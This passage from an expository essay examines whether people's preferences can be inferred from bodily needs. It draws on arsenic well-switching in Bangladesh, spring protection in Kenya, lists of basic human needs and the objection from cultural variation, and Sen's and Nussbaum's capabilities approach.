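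The best-studied area is Araihazar, near Dhaka, where researchers began testing thousands of wells in 2000. *Can information alone change behavior?* (Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007) found that learning that its well was unsafe made a household 37 percentage points more likely to change wells within a year. Households that changed wells spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before.

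Other surveys found a similar gap between households with unsafe and safe wells. Opar, Pfaff and colleagues interviewed women in the area in 2004 (*Responses of 6500 households to arsenic mitigation in Araihazar, Bangladesh*, 2007). Chen, van Geen and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 people and compared them with people who had received less health education (*Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts*, 2007). Lucas, Cabral and Colford reviewed these and other studies (*Dissemination of Drinking Water Contamination Data to Consumers*, 2011).

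| Programme | Left an unsafe well | Left a safe well | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araihazar, after 6 to 12 months | 60% | 14% | Lucas and colleagues |
| Araihazar, after 2 years | 58% | 17% | Lucas and colleagues |
| Araihazar, 2004 survey | 65% | 15% | Opar and colleagues |
| Trial of two risk messages, after 9 months | 34% | 8% | Lucas and colleagues |
| Next to the study area, testing with no further education | 27% | not given | Chen and colleagues |

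In comparison areas without the programme, only 8% of people changed wells over the period covered by the first row.

This tests the inference from biology more directly than the cases of food, heat or sleep do. Before the wells were tested, households with poisoned wells behaved like neighbours with clean ones, so an observer who relied on their choices would have concluded that both were content. Someone who knew what arsenic does to the body could have predicted that people with a poisoned well would want to stop using it if they knew about the arsenic. After they learned the test results, they were about four times as likely to stop.

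Lucas and colleagues rate the strength of this evidence as low because households with unsafe wells may differ in other ways from those with safe ones, though this matters less when close neighbours are compared. The researchers also urged people to switch, so some may have been following advice. Urine tests support people's reports that they switched, since arsenic in the urine fell by 46% among those who moved to a well marked safe. *Evolution of households' responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh* (Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues, 2014) found that when households were revisited in 2008, few had returned to their old wells and many more had left unsafe ones.

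Households were also more likely to switch wells when their own well had more arsenic and when a safe well was closer. Opar and colleagues found that the share who switched rose from 50% at the lowest unsafe levels of arsenic to 80% at the highest, and fell from 68% where a safe well was within 50 metres to 44% where the nearest was more than 150 metres away. *Well‐Switching to Reduce Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh* puts the probability of switching below 30% when the nearest safe well is more than 100 metres away. Opar and colleagues suspect that their figure for long distances is too high, because their maps lacked many new wells. In *A cluster-based randomized controlled trial promoting community participation in arsenic mitigation efforts*, 57% of those who stayed with an unsafe well gave distance as a reason. Another 20% stayed because the family owned the well, and 11% because the owners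 of nearby safe wells would not share.

The red and green paint divided wells into two categories, although the risk rises gradually with the amount of arsenic. Any reduction in arsenic can improve health, according to J-PAL's *Belief Formation of Risks of Arsenic in Bangladesh*, but a family whose well contains 400 micrograms per litre can't learn from the paint that a neighbour's well with 60 is safer. In *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication*, Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues (2013) told some households that less arsenic is always safer, but these households were no more likely to switch wells than those told only about the national limit.

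### One poison exchanged for another hazard

In Barisal, a heavily contaminated district in the south where deep, arsenic-free wells were fairly common, almost everyone switched. Before 2000, more than 65% of households had used contaminated wells. When Buchmann and colleagues tested stored drinking water there in 2009, only 1% of households were still drinking water with too much arsenic.

The same researchers found that child deaths had risen after the testing campaign. Mortality was 46% higher in households with contaminated wells than in households with clean ones, although the rates had been almost identical before. Backyard wells supply water that is nearly free of germs. Families who gave them up had to carry and store water, or went back to ponds. Where deep wells were close by, child mortality did not measurably increase.

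These families had learned about the arsenic but probably not about the extra risk of diarrhoea, so their choice was only partly informed. The case also shows why it is risky to infer a preference from one bodily hazard at a time. It was reasonable to infer that people wanted water without arsenic, but they would also have wanted water without cholera, and the arsenic limit alone could not show how they would weigh one risk against the other.

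How bad the trade was depends on how much harm arsenic does. Buchmann and colleagues found no measurable effect on adult life expectancy. A later study by Fen Wu and colleagues followed 10,977 adults and found fewer deaths from chronic disease among those whose exposure had fallen (HealthDay, *Reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality*, 2025). According to Columbia Public Health, people who went from high to low exposure died at the same rate as people whose exposure had always been low. The later study is stronger evidence about adults because it measured arsenic in each person's urine over many years, but people who cut their exposure may also have been better off in other ways. Dirty water is dangerous to children whichever result is right.

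### The price of a cleaner spring in Kenya

Bangladeshi households gave up a lot of time for safer water, but rural Kenyans seem to have valued it much less. In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2011) studied a charity that encased springs in concrete, in random order, so that clean water flowed from a pipe. Faecal contamination at the springs fell by 66% and diarrhoea among young children fell by about a quarter.

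Most households could choose between several water sources, so the researchers looked at how much further people would walk to a protected spring. In simplified form, their model gives each trip a value of:

*b* × (1 if the spring is protected, otherwise 0) − *c* × (minutes of walking) + other influences

Dividing *b* by *c* gives the value of protection in minutes. After a correction for errors in reported walking times, the basic estimate was 0.51 / 0.145, or about 3.5 minutes a trip. In a fuller version of the model, which let tastes differ between households, the average value over a year was 32.4 working days of walking.

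The researchers converted days into money by comparing how far residents said they would walk for clean water with how much they said they would pay for it. This valued a day's time at less than 9 cents, about 7% of the local wage. At that rate, a year of cleaner water was worth $2.96 to a household, which implies that households valued preventing a case of child diarrhoea at most at $0.89 and preventing a child's death at most at $769. If time is worth a quarter of the wage, the last figure rises to $2,715, which is still less than health planners usually assume.

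Asking people directly produced higher but less stable values. Households said they would pay $17.64 a year on average. The average was $23.91 among households first asked about 500 shillings and $12.62 among those first asked about 250.

The $769 figure does not show how much these parents valued a child's life, because the calculation assumes that they knew how much a protected spring reduced the risk of death. A typical child might go from five bouts of diarrhoea a year to four, which a parent could easily fail to notice. Kremer and colleagues treat the low willingness to pay for prevention as better established than the exact amounts.

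### Why people stay exposed after a warning

Some people may not believe the warning. In Araihazar, repeated health education roughly doubled switching compared with testing alone, which would make sense if many people needed convincing. Ignorance is a weaker explanation in Kenya than it first appears, because people who knew that dirty water causes diarrhoea did not value protected springs more. It also explains little about smokers. In a 1985 American survey analysed by the economist Kip Viscusi, smokers on average put the chance of getting lung cancer from smoking at more than one in three, well above the true figure. They may still have thought that they would be luckier than other smokers, or would stop in time.

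Lack of money matters more for things that people have to buy. Tarozzi, Maertens and colleagues offered arsenic tests in 112 Bangladeshi villages for about $0.60, roughly the price of a kilogram of rice, and only one household in four bought one (*Demand for Information on Environmental Health Risk*, 2020). *Information and Subsidies*, which reports an experiment in Zambia, found that information about a health product did not significantly raise demand by itself but made a price subsidy more effective. By contrast, Opar and colleagues found that income had no effect on whether households changed wells, which took time rather than money. Krupoff and colleagues describe a project that gave away arsenic filters, but households had abandoned 95% of them after a year.

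Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and pleasures. Arsenic seems likely to provoke it, since the walk to a safe well is today and the illness may be twenty years away. In the trial by Tarozzi and colleagues, 30% of buyers who learned that their well was unsafe switched to another. The proportion was 56% where groups of buyers had agreed beforehand to share safe wells, and 72% where a coloured metal plate on the pump displayed the result. The plates did not change the danger from arsenic, so the 30% cannot simply measure how many people wanted to avoid it. The plates may have worked as reminders or helped neighbours find a safe well, so the trial does not prove that present bias kept people from switching.

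The evidence for present bias is better for smoking. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, and about half try in a given year, but fewer than one in ten succeed. In a Philippine trial that Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, smokers could deposit money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but people who received the offer were more likely to have quit a year later. For smokers who want to quit, a presumption based on lung damage matches their stated preference but not their behavior. It has less support for the third who don't want to quit.

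Alcohol is the clearest case in which people really prefer something else to avoiding a poison. WHO declared in 2023 that no amount of it is safe, yet most moderate drinkers are not struggling to stop. Many know that wine slightly raises their risk of cancer and would still rather have a glass with dinner. In 2016 the UK's chief medical officers set their advised weekly limit at a level where the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol is about 1%, which is at least a hundred times the risk US regulators usually aim for with a cancer-causing chemical.

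The difference is defensible, because people enjoy wine but not arsenic. A household gains nothing from the arsenic in its water and tolerates it only to avoid a longer walk or a quarrel with the neighbours. It is hard to imagine an informed family refusing an equally clean well in the same yard without the arsenic.

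## Lists of basic human needs and the objection from cultural variation

People need more than food, tolerable temperatures, sleep and clean water. Several writers have tried to list all human needs, partly so that governments and aid agencies could tell whose needs were unmet. A sound list would extend the biological floor well beyond those four bodily needs. But it would have to apply to people with very different ideas of how to live, and critics have long doubted that any list could do that and still be useful.

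### Fourteen needs from survival and reproduction

Corning (2000), in *Biological Adaptation in Human Societies*, starts from the problem of survival and reproduction, which every organism faces. He counts something as a basic need if going without it would significantly reduce an organism's ability to carry on productive activity or its chances of surviving and reproducing. He lists fourteen such needs for humans: nutrition, fresh water, thermoregulation (keeping body temperature within a narrow range), sleep, respiration, waste elimination, mobility, physical safety, physical health, mental health, communication, social relationships, reproduction and the nurturing of children.

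A need belongs on Corning's list only if it is universal and nothing else can replace it. For example, no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. The need must also vary between people only within a fairly narrow range, and failing to meet it must be closely linked to biological harm. A need counts whether or not people want it met, although Corning thinks that most of the fourteen needs have a matching motivation.

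Clothing, fuel and houses do not qualify as basic needs, because they are means of keeping warm. Corning calls such things instrumental needs and accepts that they differ from place to place. Instrumental needs can still be urgent. In the winter of 1997–98, an ice storm cut off electricity in parts of eastern Canada for several weeks, and many people who relied on electric heating had to move to emergency shelters.

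To measure how well people meet their needs, Corning counts the days on which they can function normally. He calls one such day a "Darwin", so nobody can have more than 365 in an ordinary year. In a trial calculation for 1994, the US population had a maximum of 95.15 billion Darwins. He subtracts 1.9 billion for people in prisons, hospitals and nursing homes, 4.14 billion for others whom illness or disability restricted, 1.57 billion for home care and medical visits, and 3.8 billion for everything from poor sleep to alcohol. That leaves:

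(95.15 − 11.41) / 95.15 = 0.88

The country therefore scores 880 out of 1,000. A third of the lost points come from Corning's guess that a fifth of the population functioned 20% below normal on any given day. He also mentions estimates of nearly half the population. Using half would lower the score to about 820.

The index is also a poor guide to what people want. Corning grants that even an "unhappy slave" could score near the maximum, because a Darwin measures what someone can do, not what they think of their life.

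Reproduction is the hardest item on the list to connect with preferences. Corning defends including it by arguing that evolutionary theory requires it and that few people actively do not want children, citing a 1994 book for the second claim. That claim is less true now. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of childless Americans under 50 said they were unlikely ever to have children, and more than half of those said a major reason was that they simply did not want them.

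Even if nearly everyone wanted children, reproduction would differ from a need like food, because a person who never has children may still live a long and contented life. Corning accepts that such a person is "maladapted" in the strict biological sense, but he prefers to judge reproduction across a whole population. Even if a population needs births, that is no reason to presume that any particular person wants a baby, so a floor meant to reflect people's preferences has to start from harm to the person.

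### From social life to health and autonomy

Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, start from exactly that. Ian Gough, a social policy scholar who wrote the book with the philosopher Len Doyal, later set out their argument step by step. As Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, presents it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. *Harm.* Needs are goals that everyone must achieve to avoid serious harm. Serious harm means being fundamentally disabled in pursuing whatever one believes to be good. Unhappiness alone does not count.
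2. *Participation.* People pursue their aims among other people, and learn from them what they themselves are capable of. Serious harm therefore amounts to being unable to take part in social life.
3. *Basic needs.* To act in any society, a person must have a living, working body and a mind that can deliberate and choose. The two basic needs are therefore physical health and autonomy.
4. *Intermediate needs.* Whatever contributes to health or autonomy in every culture also belongs on the list. The evidence for this comes from the natural and social sciences, including anthropology, and from people's own experience.

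Autonomy here depends on mental health, understanding one's own culture, and having opportunities to do things that matter in it, not just on being left alone. Doyal and Gough add a more demanding "critical autonomy", the ability to question the rules of one's society and help change them.

They name eleven intermediate needs. Six mainly serve health: good food and clean water, protective housing, safety at work, safe surroundings, medical care, and safe contraception and childbirth. The other five mainly serve autonomy: security in childhood, close relationships, freedom from violence, a secure livelihood, and a suitable education. They leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

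Unlike Corning's, the argument provides a way to infer preferences from needs. Almost anything a person might want to do, from raising goats to writing operas, requires a working body and mind. An observer who knows nothing about a person's aims can therefore presume that the person wants to keep the means of pursuing them. This presumption can be wrong, because a person may sacrifice their health for one of those aims. It is also weaker for needs further down the list, since many people have pursued their aims with little schooling or economic security.

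Doyal and Gough's standard is also much higher than a biological minimum. They ask for optimal health and autonomy, and in practice they used Sweden, the best-performing country at the time, as the benchmark. Many people in countries that do worse than Sweden suffer no serious harm. The development scholar Des Gasper called this "over-reach", because an argument about avoiding harm is used to support a much richer idea of human flourishing. Gough conceded that the criticism was "well taken". Corning says more bluntly that theirs is a theory of well-being disguised as a theory of basic needs.

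### Where the lists agree

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Braybrooke took a different approach in 1987, asking what a person must have to carry out the four social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. He also compared existing lists and adopted what they had in common. He included "course-of-life" needs, which people typically have over a lifetime in their society, and set aside "adventitious" needs, which arise only from a particular project, such as a climber's need for rope.

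The three lists can be matched up roughly as follows.

| Corning | Doyal and Gough | Braybrooke |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition, fresh water | Nutritious food and clean water | Food and water |
| Thermoregulation | Protective housing | A life-supporting relation to the environment |
| Sleep | No separate entry | Periodic rest |
| Physical safety | Physical security, safe workplace and environment | Freedom from harassment |
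| Social relationships | Significant primary relationships | Companionship, social acceptance |
| Communication | Appropriate education (in part) | Education |
| Reproduction | Safe birth control and child-bearing | Sexual activity (in part) |
| Nurturing of children | A secure childhood | No separate entry |
| No separate entry | Economic security | Recreation |

All three lists include food, water, protection from the surroundings, physical safety and company. They differ most over sex, children and leisure. Doyal and Gough include safe birth control as well as safe child-bearing, so their list suits people whether or not they want children, while Corning's entry suits only those who do. Doyal and Gough probably omit sleep because they concentrate on what a society can provide, and a society cannot give people sleep.

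*Sufficiency as a Value Standard* (Gough, 2023) cites a survey by the development economist Sabina Alkire, which found that more than 30 lists of the dimensions of human fulfilment broadly overlap. The overlap is some evidence that the lists describe something real. It would be stronger evidence if the writers had worked independently, because people who build on each other's lists can repeat each other's mistakes.

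### Camels, subways and copies of the Koran

The agreement may also reflect the wording. "Nutrition" and "companionship" are broad enough for anyone to accept, but people asked what they need tend to be more specific, and their answers can differ widely between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a hypothetical example in which members of a Bedouin tribe say they need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, while young New Yorkers say they need fast internet and a reliable subway.

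What people count as a need also changes over time. Refrigerators and central heating were once luxuries, and many people now consider them needs. According to this objection, a need is just a desire that a society has come to expect its members to satisfy, and biology has little to do with it. Gilbert Rist, whom Corning quotes, wrote in 1980 that needs "are constructed by the social structure and have no objective content".

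Soper (1993), in a review that shares the title of Doyal and Gough's book *A Theory of Human Need*, frames the objection as a dilemma. Even a committed relativist can agree with Aristotle that people need whatever life and the good require, but this is too general to help anyone design a housing policy. To be useful, Aristotle would have had to be more specific, and he might then have listed good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something quite different for women and slaves. The more specific a list is, the greater the risk that it presents one culture's idea of a good life as an objective need.

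Soper presents this as a risk, not as proof that nobody can write a good list. She admires Doyal and Gough for facing the problem, and worries more about the political effects of relativism, which gives people an excuse to ignore deprivation elsewhere.

### The reply from satisfiers

Defenders of universal needs answer that the Bedouin and the New Yorkers disagree about satisfiers, the ways of meeting needs. Camels and subways, for example, both meet a need for mobility. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef made the distinction between needs and satisfiers central to his work in the 1980s. He named nine needs (subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom) and argued that they are the same in every culture and period, while the satisfiers change. One satisfier can meet several needs. His example is breastfeeding, which contributes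 to a baby's subsistence, protection, affection and identity.

This reply explains much of the variation, but it is too easy to extend. Doyal and Gough count food as a need, while Max-Neef counts it only as a satisfier of the need for subsistence. If defenders may move to a more general need whenever two cultures disagree, no cultural difference can count against their list, and the list becomes as uninformative as Soper feared.

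Doyal and Gough try to prevent this with what they call universal satisfier characteristics, properties that help to meet a need in every culture, such as the calories in a meal or a house's ability to keep out the weather and disease-carrying insects. These are specific enough to measure but do not favour any particular cuisine or style of building. Doyal and Gough make a similar argument about illness. People in different cultures explain severe depression in incompatible ways, but sufferers everywhere report hopelessness and lack of energy, and it disables them in much the same ways.

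The argument is strongest where the shortfall injures the body. A diet of 1,000 kcal a day will harm an adult in Cairo or in Kansas. A universal measure of "appropriate education" is harder to find, since the right education for a herder may be of little use to an accountant. The philosopher David Miller separates basic needs, which must be met for a decent life in any society, from societal needs, which must be met for a decent life in a particular society. Food is a basic need, and literacy is a societal need in technologically advanced countries. This distinction seems right, but an observer can't identify societal needs from biology alone and also has to study the society.

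Some things people say they need, such as the copies of the Koran, are not satisfiers for anything on these lists. The copies could count as education or as a source of companionship, but a devout Muslim would hardly agree that another book or a social club would do as well. Gasper complained that Doyal and Gough leave out religion and sex by concentrating on health and autonomy. They are consistent in omitting both, because people can be healthy and autonomous without either. But people may care more about something missing from the list than about several things on it.

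### The Bena Bena taboo on chicken and eggs

This may have been true of the Bena Bena of highland Papua New Guinea, whom Corning mentions. They had a taboo against eating chicken and eggs, even though both were plentiful and the population was short of protein. Corning's source is *Sick Societies* (1992), in which the anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected customs he considered harmful to the people who practised them.

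The distinction between needs and satisfiers partly answers the objection. The Bena Bena needed protein, not chicken in particular, so beans or fish could have met the need without offending anyone. An aid worker who brought eggs would have been imposing a satisfier rather than just acting on the need. But if no other source of protein was available, the taboo conflicted directly with the need, and the people kept the taboo.

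They may not have known that they were short of protein, since most dietary deficiencies are hard to recognise. In that case they were like the Bangladeshi families who drank from poisoned wells before anyone tested the water, and they might have given up the taboo once they understood the harm it did. Or they may have known that eggs would make them stronger and still preferred to keep the taboo, as many hungry people elsewhere would refuse to eat a dog. We cannot tell which from their diet alone. Someone would have to explain the deficiency to them and see what they did.

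The deficiency is also in some doubt. Since about 1970, nutritionists have puzzled over highlanders in Papua New Guinea who live mainly on sweet potatoes and eat much less protein than the standard requirement, yet have well-developed muscles. The Bena Bena may have been malnourished, but a low protein intake alone would not prove it.

Another case from the same highlands suggests that outsiders should be slow to dismiss a custom. The Enga grow sweet potatoes in mounds of mulch more than half a metre high. They told researchers that the crop would not grow without the mounds, but could not say why. The mounds were most common where frost was most likely, and they probably serve to protect the plants from it. An agricultural adviser who dismissed the practice as superstition because the Enga could not explain it could have led them to lose their harvest.

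### What surveys across countries can establish

Most evidence about whether needs are universal comes from large surveys that ask people about their lives. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) analysed Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries, collected between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region, people who said more of these needs were met tended to report greater wellbeing. Food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives overall, while social support and respect mattered most for pleasant feelings.

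The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in the 1940s that people pursue higher needs mainly after meeting more basic ones. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's account of the study, Diener calls Maslow's theory "largely correct" but adds that people can have good relationships and fulfil themselves even when their basic needs are not fully met. So a hungry person may care a great deal about friends and respect, and may be unwilling to give them up for a better diet.

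Tay and Diener's results are evidence against the idea that needs come entirely from each society. They do not show that the list is complete, because respondents could answer only about the six needs the researchers had chosen. Cheerful people may also rate both their lives and their circumstances more favourably, which would by itself produce some of the correlation between the two.

Other surveys ask the public which things are necessities. In Britain in 1983, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley showed 1,174 people a list of 35 items and asked which ones everyone should be able to afford. They counted an item as a necessity if at least half chose it. Heating for the living areas had the most support, at 97%. In a similar survey in 2012, support for heating was almost the same, but support for a telephone had risen from 43% to 77%. This fits the distinction between needs and satisfiers fairly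 well, since people needed company and information in 1983 too, but it was easier then to get them without a telephone.

Researchers have since used the method in other countries. In a 2006 survey in South Africa, large majorities chose a weatherproof house and warm clothing, as in Britain, but most people also chose a nearby place of worship, which is on none of the three lists above. Such surveys test a list better than satisfaction questions do, because respondents can reject items. But they measure only what people think others should not have to go without, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

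Some studies let people discuss the question first. Gough describes British focus groups that have met since 2008 to agree on what a household needs for an acceptable minimum standard of living, and similar expert-led research in several EU countries. Participants have agreed to an impressive extent, on budgets much more generous than official minimum incomes. But the budgets include cars and imported food. If everyone in the UK lived on the British budget, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by only 37%, to 7.3 tonnes per person, which is far more than the planet could sustain if everyone in the world emitted as much. A family in a village without buses may need a car, but only because of how other people have arranged the family's surroundings.

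### High life satisfaction with very little money

Some communities seem to be satisfied with far less than such budgets. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes a survey of 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, most with an estimated income of less than $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and it was above 8 at four sites. In the Gallup poll, only rich countries have scores that high.

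This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with their lives without much money, but much weaker evidence that they can be satisfied when their needs are unmet. Families who grow their own food, fetch water from a clean stream and build their own houses may lack very little on Corning's list, even if their cash income is low. To challenge the idea of universal needs, researchers would have to find people who were hungry, cold or ill but just as satisfied.

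Differences in wording may also explain part of the gap with the Gallup results. The World Values Survey, which asks about life satisfaction, finds more high scores in poor countries than Gallup does. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral, and warns that people in different cultures express happiness differently. People's reasons for their answers varied between the societies, but people in all three mentioned health. This supports the lists slightly, and more convincingly than a high average would, because people brought up health themselves.

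### Decent living standards

In 2018, Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published a more recent list, the "decent living standards", which tries to specify what people need in enough detail to plan for it. They proposed a universal set of material conditions for basic wellbeing that each society could adapt to its own customs. The list includes enough food, a solid house with about ten square metres of floor space per person, a comfortable indoor temperature, clean water and a toilet at home, a clean stove, clothing, health care, schooling and transport. It also includes a refrigerator, a phone and a television. According to Gough, the UN's climate panel used the idea in its 2022 report to argue that cuts in consumption should spare people's basic needs.

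Later researchers have estimated how much energy it would take to provide everything on the list, and who goes without. Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues found in 2021 that more people lacked some of these things than lived in extreme poverty as the World Bank then defined it. Any single headcount depends on how many items a person must lack to be included. By UN estimates, about 2.1 billion people had no safely managed drinking water at home in 2024, and a similar number cooked with smoky fuels in 2023. At least two billion people therefore lack one or more items, about three times as many as FAO counts as hungry. The real number must be higher, because some people without clean stoves do have safe water.

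The items on the list depend on biology to different degrees. The food requirement is based on energy and nutrient needs, and the clean stove is included because smoke harms the lungs. The case for a television depends on what people in a society usually own and talk about, so a television is closer to one of Miller's societal needs. People may well want televisions more than clean stoves, and in many poor villages they buy televisions first.

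Even when a need is well founded, a particular way of meeting it can fail. Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone followed about 2,600 households in eastern India for up to four years after a charity began offering them cheap stoves with chimneys. The stoves reduced how much smoke people inhaled in the first year, but the effect then disappeared because households used the stoves irregularly and did not maintain them. The smoke was harming these families whether or not they used the stoves, and we can safely presume they would have preferred clean air. But they also had meals to cook, and they thought this particular stove was more trouble than it was worth.

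## The capabilities approach and the choice not to use what is provided

The families in eastern India who let their chimney stoves fall into disrepair had a means of getting cleaner air but still breathed smoke. Counting stoves would have suggested that their need was met, while measuring smoke would have suggested that it wasn't. In 1979 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at what people are really able to do and be. His idea, now known as the capabilities approach, allows for people who could easily have what their bodies need but decide against it.

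### Sen's objections to counting goods and satisfaction

One common way to judge how well people are doing is to add up their goods or income. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people. The richer one eats more, but also has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease, and so is the worse nourished of the two. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

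| | Eats | Absorbs | Absorbed energy | Needs | Shortfall | Would have to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer person | 2,600 kcal | 80% | 2,080 kcal | 2,400 kcal | 320 kcal | 3,000 kcal |
| Poorer person | 2,000 kcal | 95% | 1,900 kcal | 2,000 kcal | 100 kcal | 2,105 kcal |

In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen directed this argument at the philosopher John Rawls, who judged people's advantages by their share of "primary goods" such as income and basic liberties. Rawls described these as "things that every rational man is presumed to want", so he too relied on a presumption about preferences. Sen accused him of "fetishism", because the same goods do different things for different people.

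Another approach is to measure how satisfied people are. Sen imagines a disabled man who cannot move around but is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he has a cheerful temperament or expects a reward in the afterlife. A government that based its help on satisfaction would see no reason to help him. Sen thinks the man still has a claim to help because he cannot move around.

This is a good argument against relying on happiness surveys, but a weaker one against asking people what they want. Sen himself sees nothing puzzling about someone who still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it. The cheerful man might well accept a wheelchair if offered one. Asking fails only if deprivation has changed what he wants as well as how he feels.

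### Functionings and capabilities

Sen uses the term "functionings" for the states and activities that a person achieves, such as being well nourished or cycling to work. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a bicycle gives no transport to someone without legs. Its usefulness to anyone else depends on things like road conditions and social norms.

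In *Commodities and Capabilities*, also from 1985, Sen wrote the relationship as:

*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

Here *x* stands for the goods a person has, and *c*(*x*) for the useful properties of those goods, such as the calories in rice. The function *f* describes how the person turns those properties into functionings, and *b* is the resulting combination of functionings. A person's capability is the set of combinations they could reach, given the goods they can get and the ways they can use them. Curing the richer person's parasites would change *f* and enlarge that set without extra food.

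The set contains combinations of options, and this matters. A mother who can feed either herself or her children properly, but not both, lacks access to enough food even though each option is within her reach. The families in Barisal who could drink water free of arsenic or water free of germs, but not water free of both, were in a similar position.

### The person who fasts and the person who starves

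Sen describes two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has no alternative. The other is religious and has chosen to fast. A doctor who examined only their bodies could not tell them apart, but their capability sets differ:

- poor person: {undernourished}
- religious person: {undernourished, well nourished}

Sen suggests that we could also describe what the two people are doing more fully. Fasting means going without food when food is available, so only one of them is fasting. On this description, they differ even in what they achieve.

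If a biological floor required everyone to be well nourished, both people would fall below it, which would imply that somebody should get the religious man to eat. Only the poor woman is below a floor that requires everyone to be able to eat enough. Physiology still determines how much food people must be able to get, such as the 3,000 kcal in the table.

We then presume only that people want to be able to eat enough, not that they want to eat enough, which is a weaker presumption and more often true. It fits the man who fasts, since he presumably wants food to be there when he finishes, and his fast would mean little if he had nothing to give up. Few people would want to lose access to an adequate diet, though some do want to lose other options. Smokers in the Philippines, for example, deposited money they would forfeit if they smoked.

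The disadvantage is that access is harder to observe than bodily condition. A low body weight could mean that a woman is fasting, that she is poor, or that her in-laws control the kitchen. Distance is also an incomplete guide to access, since she cannot use a safe well 50 metres away if its owner refuses to share it.

In practice, Sen often relies on measures of bodily condition. To study discrimination against women in India, he used figures on death, illness and undernourishment. These showed, for example, that undernourishment was more common among rural girls than among boys from the same villages. This approach is reasonable because nobody supposes that the girls were fasting by choice. A measured shortfall is good evidence that people lack access, unless there is some sign that they chose to go without.

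The Chinese households that spent their rice subsidy on tastier food are a less clear case. If they could have afforded the recommended calories by eating little except rice, they had access to enough energy, but only by giving up almost everything they enjoyed eating. Setting an access floor therefore requires a judgment about how much else a person can reasonably be expected to give up, which cannot be derived from physiology.

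### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen has always declined to draw up a definitive list of capabilities. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, explains that he wants the people affected by a policy to decide which ones matter, through public discussion and democratic procedures. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice needs a list. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she gives ten central capabilities, and bodily facts bear on some much more than on others:

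| Capability | What a person should be able to do or have | What bodily facts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | A great deal |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and adequately sheltered | A great deal |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make choices about sex and reproduction | Something, mainly about injury |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Learn, think, create and worship | Something, since malnutrition can impair learning |
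| Emotions | Love, grieve, and live without crippling fear | Something, since severe neglect harms infants |
| Practical reason | Form and question a plan of life | Little |
| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect | Little beyond the harm that isolation does |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals and nature | Very little |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy leisure | Very little |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property, seek work | Very little |

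Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee every citizen a minimum level, or threshold, of each capability. A surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so a government cannot offset hunger by offering more political freedom. She leaves the exact levels largely to each country. Physiologists could help set the thresholds for life and bodily health, but they would have little to contribute on most of the other capabilities.

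### Why children are different

For adults, Nussbaum mainly wants to secure the opportunity. She uses Sen's example that a person with plenty of food may always choose to fast. For children, she is willing to require the functioning itself. A child has to go to school, whether or not they want to, because an adult who never learned to read cannot just decide to read the newspaper.

The argument is at least as strong for the body. An infant who gets too little iodine may suffer permanent brain damage, and getting enough later will not restore the lost opportunities. Young children also cannot weigh a meal today against their health in twenty years. So a floor for children should be defined by what they eat, not just by whether there is food in the house.

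But the reasoning also applies to adults. Someone who goes without food for long enough, as in a hunger strike, may suffer damage that removes later choices, and the volunteers in the Minnesota experiment became indecisive well before their lives were in danger. Nussbaum partly accepts this, since she allows governments to promote functioning in adults when it is crucial to their other capabilities, within limits set by respect for their choices. Age is therefore a rough proxy for whether the person can judge the risk and whether the harm is reversible.

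### Two ways to justify the list

Nussbaum has defended her list in two main ways. In her earlier work she followed Aristotle and asked which activities are so central that we would hardly recognise a life without them as human. Everyone gets hungry, is vulnerable to injury and begins life as a helpless infant, and people in very different cultures tell stories about these experiences. Nussbaum insisted that she was evaluating human life from within, not trying to derive values from biology.

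Later she also appealed to informed desire, meaning what people want when they have adequate information and nobody is intimidating them. She observed that women who have learned to read or gained control of property rarely want to go back. Bessey (2015), in *Humanity, Virtue, Justice*, separates the earlier approach from the later one and asks why both reach the same conclusions.

Reflection on human nature and the desires of informed people could easily lead to different conclusions. Reflection might support including a relationship with other species on Nussbaum's list, while a well-informed person might have no interest in animals. If she goes by what informed people want, she may have to drop items from the list. If she discounts desires that conflict with the list, those that remain cannot provide independent support for it. The philosopher Alison Jaggar objected in 2006 that Nussbaum's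 method gives the theorist too much power to decide whose opinions count.

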